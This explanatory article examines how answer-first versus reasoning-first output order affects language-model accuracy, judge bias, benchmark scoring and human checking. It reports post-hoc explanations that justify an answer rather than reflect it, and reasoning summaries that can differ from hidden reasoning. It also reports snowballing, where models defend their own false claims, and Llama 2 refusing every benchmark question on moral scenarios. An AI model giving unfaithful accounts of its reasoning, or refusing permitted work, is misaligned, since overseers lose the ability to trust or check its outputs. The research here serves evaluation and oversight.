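# Answer First or Reasoning First: How Output Order Affects AI Evaluation, Grading and Oversight

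## What it means to answer before or after reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Given a question, it can state an answer and then explain it, or it can work through the problem in writing and then answer. For most language models, the order determines which text the model has available when it produces the answer. The order can therefore change the answer, how closely the explanation relates to it, and how easily someone else can check it.

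An answer-first output gives the answer, score or verdict before any written reasoning, and a reasoning-first output gives it afterwards. Reasoning written before the answer is usually called chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined this as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. They chose the term partly because what researchers had called explanations or solutions typically came after the answer.

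The same choice arises when the output is a judgment on other work. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare other outputs (the candidates), often in place of a human assessor. A reward model similarly scores outputs during training, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which developers collect pairs of responses and train the reward model to score the preferred one higher. This kind of reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score without writing any text. A generative reward model instead writes text, usually a critique, and a program extracts the reward from it. Lambert treats generative reward models and LLM judges as the same thing.

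### One token at a time

Standard language models write from left to right in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

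p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The bar means "given". No factor depends on a later token, so if the required layout puts the answer first, the model must commit to it before writing any of the reasoning. Diffusion language models are an exception because they refine all positions of a text in parallel.

Write q for the question, r for a reasoning text and a for the answer. Answer-first generation draws the answer from p(a | q). Reasoning-first generation draws a reasoning text from p(r | q) and then an answer from p(a | q, r). Over many runs, the answers follow this distribution:

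P(a | q) = Σ_r p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this sum in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* and warn that it differs from the "non-thinking" probability p(a | q). Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because r ranges over every reasoning text the model might write. Each reply contains only one r, and its answer depends on that r.

### A worked example

Take the question "What is 17 × 6 − 45?", whose answer is 57. Every probability in this example is invented. Suppose that a model, when it must answer at once, gives 57 with probability 0.30. When it writes the multiplication first, it writes one of two things:

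| First step written | Probability of writing it | Probability of then answering 57 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 102 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| 17 × 6 = 92 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.857, compared with 0.30 for the direct answer. After the wrong first step, the model will most likely subtract correctly and answer 47.

The formula does not guarantee an improvement. If the model wrote the correct first step only 20% of the time, the total would be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.206, which is worse than answering at once.

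The two orders can also agree, either because the question is easy or because the reasoning has no influence on the answer. For an easy question like 2 + 3 − 1, the model might answer 4 directly with probability 0.98, and it might get each of the two written steps right with probability 0.99, which also comes to about 0.98. To see the second case, suppose the model answers 57 with probability 0.30 whichever first step it has written. Then the sum is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.30, the same as the answer-first figure. A reader would see a multiplication followed by an answer and naturally assume that the first led to the second.

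### Why writing the step down can help

Probability theory alone does not predict a gap between the orders. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that a well-defined distribution over a sequence gives the same joint probability whichever order one multiplies it out in. Applied to reasoning and answers, a model with one coherent joint distribution would satisfy

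p(a | q) · p(r | q, a) = p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

and summing both sides over r makes the two answer distributions identical. Real models carry no such guarantee. "Answer, then reasoning" and "reasoning, then answer" are different strings, and learning to predict one does not force a model to predict the other consistently. A gap therefore reflects what the model has learned and what it can compute before it has to write.

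The architecture partly explains this. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information about each token upwards through a stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. Written reasoning therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

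The benefit of reasoning before answering also depends on the training data. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages connect France directly to an oceanic climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets a model reach the answer through two familiar inferences instead of a single unfamiliar one.

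They prove a version of this for an idealized chain of variables, where the learner sees only neighbouring pairs and the training objective also pulls its estimates towards uniform guessing. For two variables that never appear together, the direct estimate is just the uniform guess. Estimating it through the variables in between gives a mixture of the true probability and the uniform guess, which is closer to the truth. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives the general condition that intermediate text is useful when p(a | q) is harder to model than p(r | q) and p(a | q, r). Intermediate text adds little when the training text often states the answer directly.

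### An explanation cannot change an answer that came before it

This follows from the model writing left to right. Once it has produced "57", it generates the explanation from p(e | q, a), where e is the explanation. The probability of a does not depend on e. The model writes text likely to follow "57", or "47" if it wrote that instead, and such text tends to support the answer whether or not the answer is right. An explanation that justifies an already settled answer is called a post-hoc explanation.

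The *request* for an explanation can affect the answer, because it comes before the answer in the prompt. If i stands for that instruction, the model draws its answer from p(a | q, i), which may differ from p(a | q). Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, make the same distinction for prompts that contain solved examples. In their predict-then-explain format, the model's own explanation cannot affect its prediction, but the explanations in the examples can.

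"The answer" here means the one the model wrote before explaining. If a model writes 47, works through the sum, finds a mistake and ends with 57, the second answer did have reasoning before it, so the result depends on which number the scoring program picks up. A model that answers first still processes the whole question through all its layers before it writes the first token of the answer, but it leaves no written record of that computation.

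### Generation, grading and reading

There are three different orders that "answer first" might describe, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Generation order is the order in which the model produces the text, and the formulas above concern only generation order. Grading order refers to what a grader sees before deciding, and reading order refers to what a person reads first on the page.

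Grading order is easy to overlook because an LLM judge also generates text. Let c be the candidate answer and v the verdict. A judge that gives its verdict at once draws it from p(v | q, c). A judge that reasons first draws its reasoning r from p(r | q, c) and then v from p(v | q, c, r). All three distributions are conditioned on c. Telling the judge to reason before scoring changes its generation order, but it still sees the candidate before it reasons, and the candidate may influence both the reasoning and the verdict. This influence from something seen earlier is called anchoring. Other material can also enter the judge's context before it reasons. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes production systems in which a judge's earlier score stays in the context of a later call, for instance as a tag on a revised draft.

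When a standard model writes a single visible text, the user reads it in the order the model generated it. The two orders can differ with a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it replies, usually in a separate channel. The same mechanism generates both the reasoning and the reply. In the GPT-OSS format, as the blog post *what is reasoning* shows, they form one stream of tokens that a parser splits at special markers. If the product hides the reasoning, the user may see an answer-first reply that opens with "57", although the model wrote out the multiplication beforehand.

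Any explanation later in that reply is newly written and may not match the hidden reasoning. Even a provider's summary of that reasoning can differ from it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may omit the hedging and backtracking that a checker would want to see, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

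### Three experimental conditions

Studies of output order compare some or all of the following conditions, and not always the same pair.

| Condition | What the model writes | What can influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The answer | The question |
| Answer, then explanation | The answer, followed by a justification | The question and the request to explain |
| Reasoning, then answer | A chain of thought, followed by the answer | The question, the request to reason and the reasoning itself |

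The most common design compares reasoning-then-answer with answer-only, but these conditions differ in the prompt, the amount of text, and whether any reasoning precedes the answer. The comparison can show that asking for a chain of thought helps, but not that order is the cause. Answer-then-explanation is a better control because the model is still asked for reasoning and still writes some, but only after it has answered. Wei and colleagues included such a condition to test whether the model depends on the chain of thought or whether the prompt merely helps it recall relevant knowledge. Comparing answer-only with answer-then-explanation isolates the effect of asking for reasoning.

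When a model's reasoning is hidden, the label on an experimental condition may not describe what the model did. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to set its reasoning effort to "none". A tester who asks that model for only the answer may well receive only an answer, but cannot assume that the model did not reason first.

### Four yardsticks

**Accuracy** is the share of answers that are correct or, for a judge, the share of verdicts that agree with a trusted label.

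**Faithfulness** is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, since anyone who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

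**Grader bias** is the systematic influence of something other than a candidate's quality on a judge's assessment. Anchoring is one form. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes two others: position bias, where the judge favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt, and verbosity bias, where it favours the longer response. A related measure, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong candidates that a judge accepts.

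**Ease of human checking** is how readily a person can tell from the output whether to accept it. The typical failure is overreliance, or accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. A related idea, monitorability, is how well a human or automated overseer can detect relevant behaviour by reading a model's reasoning or other output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer).

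One of these can easily improve while another stays the same or gets worse. In the arithmetic example, a reply of "17 × 6 = 92, so the answer is 47" is wrong. Its reasoning may still be faithful, because the 92 led to the 47, and anyone with a calculator can find the mistake in seconds. A bare "57" is right, but the reader has to redo the sum to check it. If candidates start to include long written reasoning, a judge with verbosity bias may raise their scores even though no more of their answers are correct.

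An explanation's usefulness to people is also not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct outputs, but the highlights never reflect how the model reached its output. Li and colleagues argue that a monitor's success does not establish that a trace is faithful, nor does evidence of faithfulness establish that a monitor can use the trace to catch a given behaviour.

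## The same question answered in both orders

The most direct way to test output order is to ask the same model the same question twice, requesting the answer first once and the reasoning first once. Any difference in accuracy must then come from the order, the wording of the request, or chance. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2018. The results up to 2023 come from old models, most of them far weaker than any in common use now, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the effect today.

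### Explain then predict, or predict then explain

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a system has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the first describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed, the right label is "contradiction", because someone holding a stick is not empty-handed.

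They built both orders out of LSTMs, a kind of neural network that Transformers have since largely replaced. In the answer-first system, a classifier picked the label and a second component explained it. In the reasoning-first system, one network wrote an explanation and another picked the label after seeing only that explanation. The answer-first labels were slightly more accurate, at 83.96% against 81.71%, but the explanations were much worse. When the researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, 34.68% of the answer-first explanations were correct (counting only pairs with a correct label), compared with 64.27% of the reasoning-first ones.

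Order does not account for all of that gap. The better reasoning-first system had an attention mechanism that the answer-first system lacked, and without it the reasoning-first figure was 49.8%. Camburu and colleagues also selected the answer-first system for its label accuracy and the reasoning-first system for how well it predicted the explanations. In their reasoning-first design, the label has to depend on the explanation because the second network receives no other input. This is not true of ordinary chain of thought, where a language model can still base its answer on the question alone, regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

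Wei and colleagues compared the two orders in large language models in 2022, using prompts that contained a few solved examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's LaMDA 137B solved 6.5% when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they put a chain of thought before the answer. With the same chain of thought placed after the answer, it solved 6.1%, which counts against the idea that the prompt merely helps with recall. To test whether the extra tokens were enough by themselves, they also had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and it solved 6.4%.

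Arithmetic is unusually well suited to written steps, and results on reading tasks were more mixed. Ye and Durrett compared the two orders on three such tasks: Synth, which asks about invented facts such as who hangs out with a student; AdvHotpot, which asks about several paragraphs, some deliberately misleading; and e-SNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent, with answer-first to the left of each arrow and reasoning-first to the right.

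| Model | Synth | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 40.2 → 29.6 | 43.3 → 52.6 | 43.4 → 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 51.3 → 47.1 | 48.7 → 54.1 | 48.7 → 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 53.6 → 58.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 59.4 → 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 81.1 → 86.9 | 77.2 → 82.4 | 69.4 → 75.6 |

Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, did better with reasoning first on every task. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since each test set had 250 questions and the results varied with the choice of examples, but InstructGPT's drop of nearly 18 points on e-SNLI is too large to be noise. Reasoning first can make a weak model miss questions it would otherwise get right. Wei and colleagues likewise found that chain of thought lowered the GSM8K scores of LaMDA models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

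Ye and Durrett also checked the explanations on Synth, where a program can tell whether each stated fact appears in the passage. InstructGPT's answer-first explanations supported its answer 95.2% of the time but were true to the passage only 51.6% of the time. With reasoning first, the figures were 64.8% and 72.8%. We would expect this if a model that has already answered mainly writes text that fits its answer. Oddly, this makes answer-first explanations more useful for checking answers. Whether the explanation was true matched whether the answer was correct in 89.6% of cases, compared with 66.5% for reasoning first, so a reader who compared the answer-first explanations with the passage would have caught most of the wrong answers.

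### Committing to an answer and defending it

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a model gives a wrong answer. They wrote 1,500 yes/no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Without being told to answer first, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) began with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 95.67% of the time.

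The flight and prime questions are hard to answer that way because, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a Transformer cannot solve them in a single step once the numbers or flight networks are large enough. GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731. When asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its own false claims in this way and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model makes an early mistake and then, to stay consistent with it, makes more mistakes that it would otherwise have avoided.

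| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, plain question | 60.13% | 83.40% |
| Wrong answers after adding "Let's think step by step" | 9.40% | 3.87% |

The error rates in the first row exaggerate how unreliable these models were in general. Every number in the prime set was prime, and the right answer to all the other questions was "No", so a model that favored the wrong answer would fail almost the whole set. That tendency less easily explains the drop between the rows. Making the sampling more random, by contrast, barely changed the error rates.

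Reasoning first did not stop the snowballing. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, 94.9% of its errors came with a false claim that it could identify as false when checking it separately. A mistake in an early step can cause errors in later ones, just as a wrong "Yes" can. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures a related pattern in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It divides the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim by the chance after a supported one. This ratio rises with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. This is partly because a model with little information about a topic will make several mistakes in a row. Among answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio is lower, from 1.08 to 1.71.

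### A request for an explanation can help by itself

*Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) found that asking newer models to justify an answer after giving it usually made the answer more accurate, whereas the 2022 ablation suggested that this was useless. The study told 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to state the answer immediately and then justify it, and compared this with a plain request for the answer. Accuracy rose in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain has to come from the instruction, because the model answers before it writes the justification, and the software can even cut the output off before the justification begins.

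The average relative improvement of 15.57% makes the gains look larger than they were, because many of the starting scores were very low. Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled its score on the AMC 12 mathematics competition, from 4.43% to 10.70%, but still got almost nine in ten problems wrong. On GSM8K, the average relative gain was about 1%, and four of the ten open models got worse. The two studies therefore roughly agree on GSM8K, the only benchmark they share. Sin and colleagues left reasoning-first prompting out of their main comparison, so their results do not show how much of the gap between the orders a better instruction could close.

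### Diffusion models separate the page from the computation

Masked diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right, so the answer's place on the page does not fix when they produce it. Such a model starts with a fixed number of blank positions, 256 in the main experiments of Yu and colleagues. At each step it predicts a token for every blank at once, using whatever text already stands on either side. It keeps the prediction it is most confident about, blanks out the others and repeats. Its confidence at position j is the probability of the likeliest token there:

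c_j = max_v p(x_j = v | x_t)

Here v ranges over the vocabulary and x_t is the partly filled text at step t.

If the layout for "What is 17 × 6 − 45?" puts the answer above the working, a left-to-right model has to write 57 before it writes 102. A diffusion model can fill in 102 first, then use it to fill in the answer above it.

Yu and colleagues tested this with ReasonOrderQA, a benchmark of 1,000 problems. Each problem requires the model to find a few numbers in a long passage of filler and use them to compute a formula. Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, scored 91.8% when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, dropped from 69.0% to 57.3% when it answered first. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored about 55% in either order, while Qwen scored about 23% when it had to answer first.

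The timing supports their explanation. LLaDA had filled in the answer by step 10 on average for the simplest formula, X + Y + Z, but not until step 203 for the hardest, (X − Y × Z) × W. When the researchers forced LLaDA to fill in the text from left to right, it completed the answer by step 14 at every level of difficulty.

There are reasons to be careful with this result:

- Even when forced to work from left to right, LLaDA fell only from 64.0% to 47.2%, which is a much smaller loss than Qwen's. Filling in easy tokens first therefore explains only part of the difference. LLaDA still computes predictions for every position at each step, so it may prepare some of the reasoning without writing it down.
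- A late answer is no guarantee of a right one. LLaDA solved about 1% of the hardest problems.
- The advantage shrinks when the answer is about as easy as the steps before it, because confidence then gives little guidance about what to fill in first. It also shrinks with more blank positions.
- Anyone free to choose the order would still have done best with Qwen and reasoning first. The diffusion models win only when something else, such as a fixed layout, forces the answer to the top.

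### The answer can still settle first

A diffusion model can settle on its answer before most of its reasoning, even when the reasoning is printed first. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) kept the usual layout, with the answer at the end, and recorded when each token became permanent. They call a response answer-first if the answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning printed above it. On the competition problems of MATH-500, with room for 512 tokens, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. A reader of these responses would see a derivation leading to a result, but the model filled in most of that derivation after the result could no longer change.

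Answering first lowered accuracy. The researchers restricted the model so that a token could become permanent only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank, which made it work roughly from left to right. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points on MATH-500 and from 76.9% to 82.5% on 1,069 GSM8K questions, where the restriction corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors but only 16.4% of the others. Adding "Let's think step by step" slightly lowered the unrestricted model's accuracy, to 74.3%, and raised its share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%.

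Perhaps the model settles early on questions it would get wrong anyway. To test this, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple choice and reserved one position for the answer letter. In one condition, they kept that position blank until about halfway through. In the other, they held back a reasoning token that would have settled at nearly the same time.

| Model | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
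|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer therefore does help, at least when a slot is reserved for it. That qualification matters because the slot itself led the model to settle the answer earlier. Dream settled it within the first 1% of the process, compared with 42% of the way through on ordinary MATH-500 problems. The benefit also depends on how much space the model has. With room for 1,024 tokens, LLaDA-8B settled only 2% of its reasoning after the answer on MATH-500, and delaying the answer gained it just 0.4 points.

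The two diffusion papers agree more than their main findings suggest. One finds that hard answers settle late when the answer is requested at the top, and the other finds that many answers settle early when it is requested at the bottom. Both imply that when the answer becomes permanent affects accuracy, wherever it appears on the page. Their timings are also close. On the MATH problems, Yu and colleagues saw LLaDA complete its answers between 19% and 29% of the way through, and the median in Yeom and colleagues' main run was 23%. The very late answers came from the hardest ReasonOrderQA formulas, which LLaDA almost never solved.

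Dream also fits both accounts. It settled nearly all its reasoning before the answer on ordinary MATH-500 problems, and its accuracy fell much more than LLaDA's when Yu and colleagues asked for the answer first. Dream's developers adapted it from a left-to-right model, and a leftover tendency to work in that order would explain both results.

The two papers do conflict on whether a diffusion model should fill in text from left to right. Strict left-to-right filling lowered LLaDA's reasoning-first score on ReasonOrderQA from 69.0% to 64.0%, whereas every version of the restriction that Yeom and colleagues tried on LLaDA-8B beat unrestricted filling. The difference in tasks may explain this, but neither paper settles it. The papers also don't show when the network internally arrived at its answer, which would require probing its activations.

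### Questions about images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, give the least consistent results. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical instructions and swapped only the order of the answer and rationale fields in the JSON output. On an image version of e-SNLI, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 score on contradictions of 79.2 with the rationale first and 52.1 with the answer first. F1 combines the share of contradictions a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4 with the rationale first.

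Winoground is a test in which the model matches captions to images that contain the same objects in different relations. Qwen's results for choosing between two images look dramatic:

| Correct image | Answer first | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 42.5% | 71.5% |
| The second | 82.5% | 55.5% |

Qwen's average accuracy was 62.5% in one output order and 63.5% in the other, so order changed which image it tended to pick but had almost no effect on how often it was right. Order barely affected LLaVA on the same task. LLaVA nearly always chose the first image, so in both orders it scored about 95% when the first image was correct and 0.8% when the second was.

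Liang and colleagues measure the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in both orders, and they treat a high share as evidence that its explanations reflect its reasoning. But on the items where the second image was correct, LLaVA's answers agreed 98.7% of the time because the model ignored what it was supposed to reason about. Low agreement could also mean that the reasoning matters a great deal, since putting the answer first should change some answers if the written rationale affects them.

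Training on explanations in both orders closed much of the gap. Qwen then scored 87.4 and 88.4 on contradictions in the two orders, and gave the same answer in both orders on 93.5% of them. Formatting errors may also explain some of the original gap, because rationale-first outputs broke the requested format more often, which made them harder for the scoring program to read.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

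Agreement between the orders has a more modest use as a sign of whether to trust an answer. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) proposed this use after several models answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. In its test, the model answers each question twice, once in each order, and the score is the percentage of answers that match. Four models from 2024 scored between 65.8% and 90.2% across the benchmarks.

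Asking a model the same question in both orders can reveal instability that accuracy scores don't show. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.5% when it answered first and 72.4% when it reasoned first, but its answers differed between the two orders on 13% of the questions. A fair test would also run each order twice, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

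When the two answers differed, the better of the two orders was right only 37% to 57% of the time. This is partly because two different answers cannot both be right, but a user can still use the disagreement to decide which questions to check. Xie also showed the model both of its responses and asked for a final decision. This raised accuracy from 42% to 54% on the TruthfulQA questions where Claude's answers differed, but the gains over whole benchmarks were mostly small. The method cannot help when both orders lead to the same wrong answer.

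Xie also reports that models with higher agreement tend to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.51 and nearly 1 for the two prompt orders. Each correlation was calculated from only four models, which is too few to be reliable.

### Which tasks depend on the order

Reasoning first helps most clearly on tasks where the model has to carry an intermediate result forward. The table compares some of these with tasks where order made little difference or answering first was better. All figures are accuracy in percent.

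| Task | Model | Answer first | Reasoning first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of two words | LaMDA 137B | 0.0 | 77.5 | Wei and colleagues |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | LaMDA 137B | 50.2 | 99.6 | Wei and colleagues |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | LaMDA 137B | 63.0 | 85.8 | Wei and colleagues |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 | 82.1 | Xie |
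| Logic questions (LogiQA) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5 | 72.4 | Xie |
| Easier questions about images (A-OKVQA) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 86.2 | Liang and colleagues |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 65.6 | Xie |

The number of steps seems to matter more than the subject. PaLM 540B, another old Google model, solved 94.1% of one-step arithmetic problems with or without a chain of thought. On problems with several steps, it solved 42.2% without one and 94.7% with one, but the comparison used answer-only prompts, so it does not isolate order. A benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to whether order matters. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, but none of Xie's four models differed by more than 2.5 points between the orders.

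Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer it would have given immediately. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude chose the correct option, that vampires are not real, when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it noted that vampires are fictional but then worked through vampire folklore and missed the point of the question.

The distinction between answering first and reasoning first hardly applies to some outputs. When Yeom and colleagues asked LLaDA for only a short answer, all 250 outputs were identical, token for token, with and without their restriction. On two sets of Python programming problems, the restriction changed accuracy by −1.2 and −0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero. A function's code is both the working and the answer, so the model has no separate conclusion to settle too early.

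## Benchmark formats: first-token scoring, JSON fields and written reasoning

Anyone who runs a benchmark has to decide whether the model may reason before it answers, and the published score often doesn't show which they chose. The setting is in the test harness, the program that sends out the questions and marks the replies. In the widely used harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, a suffix on the task name can control it. EleutherAI's *prompt formats* explains that "@mcqa" makes the harness compare the probabilities of the answer options, while the "cot" format has the model write out its reasoning and then answer.

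### Scoring a question without any writing

MMLU, the set of exam questions in 57 subjects, gives four options for each question. Its original scoring method works like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", usually after five solved examples.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one.
3. The harness looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D and ignores all the others.
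4. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

In symbols, with q for the whole prompt:

choice = argmax p(k | q), for k in {A, B, C, D}

This is first-token readout, the strictest form of answering first, because the model writes nothing. It takes little compute, needs no program to interpret a reply, and works on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. Developers also use it to get verdicts from LLM judges. But since only the ranking of the four letters matters, a model can score a point for an answer it was unlikely to write. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates this with a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not an option. The model still gets the point because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

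Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and ran the leaderboard, investigated why LLaMA 65B scored much lower there than in its developers' paper. It found three programs that scored MMLU in different ways. One compared the probabilities of the answer letters, one had the model generate a letter, and one compared the probabilities of the full answers, such as "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4". The third method adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so the wording and length of each option affect the result.

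| Model | Letter probabilities | Generated letter | Full-answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

Falcon ranks last of the three models under the first two methods and top under the third. None of the methods lets the model reason, so these differences come from how the harness reads the answer, and perhaps from small differences in the prompts.

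### Scoring what the model writes

The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then search it for an answer. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes both methods. The harness requests log-probabilities for one type of task. For the other, it has the model generate text until a stop sequence, then applies filters to extract the answer.

A benchmark can score generated text that contains no reasoning. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a switch from scoring token probabilities to scoring generated letters, which Stanford made because many companies' interfaces no longer provided probabilities. Stanford still expected the model to produce the letter directly, so the test remained answer-first.

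If the model reasons first, the harness has to find the answer in a long reply, and a careless rule can extract the wrong one. The parser in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), a paper on a family of language models, makes an exception for replies that begin "A: Let's think step by step", because it would otherwise take the "A" as the chosen option.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

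First-token scoring can record a different answer from the one a chat model would write, because the model often opens with something other than a letter. In an invented example, the most likely first token is "Sure" with probability 0.70, followed by C at 0.12 and A at 0.08. First-token scoring compares only the letters, so it records C, but the model's full reply may be "Sure! The answer is A".

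With some models, the first-token choice often differs from the written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, told six models to reply to MMLU questions with a single letter and compared the two. For Llama 2 7B, they differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text. For Mixtral 8x7B, they differed on only 9.0%. Accuracy can be similar even when a fair number of answers differ. Mistral 7B v0.1 scored 51.2% by first token and 52.0% by text, but its answers differed on 15.1% of questions.

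Refusals cause some of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero there, but first-token readout always produces a letter. Examples in the prompt can also distort first-token results. When the researchers showed Llama 2 70B a dummy example that ended "Answer: C" and then asked for its opinions on public issues, first-token readout picked C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

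In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that the first token was often not an answer. Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", and Llama 2 always began with a space. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by text. Its written answers also changed less when the researchers shuffled the options.

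All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024. The gap was smallest for those that reliably started with a letter, so it may be small for newer models too. But this gap doesn't tell us about reasoning, because the models were told to give a single letter in both cases.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

By 2024 the leading models all scored around 87% on MMLU, which made it hard to tell them apart. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024; a different team with the same two surnames) removed 5,886 questions that at least five of eight small models could answer. They added harder science and mathematics problems, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and made chain of thought the standard way to take the test. They also tested models on both benchmarks with and without chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in percent, with direct answers to the left of each arrow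 and chain of thought to the right.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 → 88.7 | 53.5 → 72.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 → 86.5 | 48.4 → 63.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 → 79.4 | 47.5 → 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 → 62.7 | 31.5 → 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 → 62.4 | 27.0 → 33.7 |

On MMLU, reasoning barely changed the stronger models' scores and lowered those of the two weakest by almost four points. On MMLU-Pro, it improved all five models' scores, GPT-4o's the most. The format therefore affects the apparent gap between models. GPT-4-Turbo beats Phi-3-medium by 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro when both answer directly and by 8 points when both reason first.

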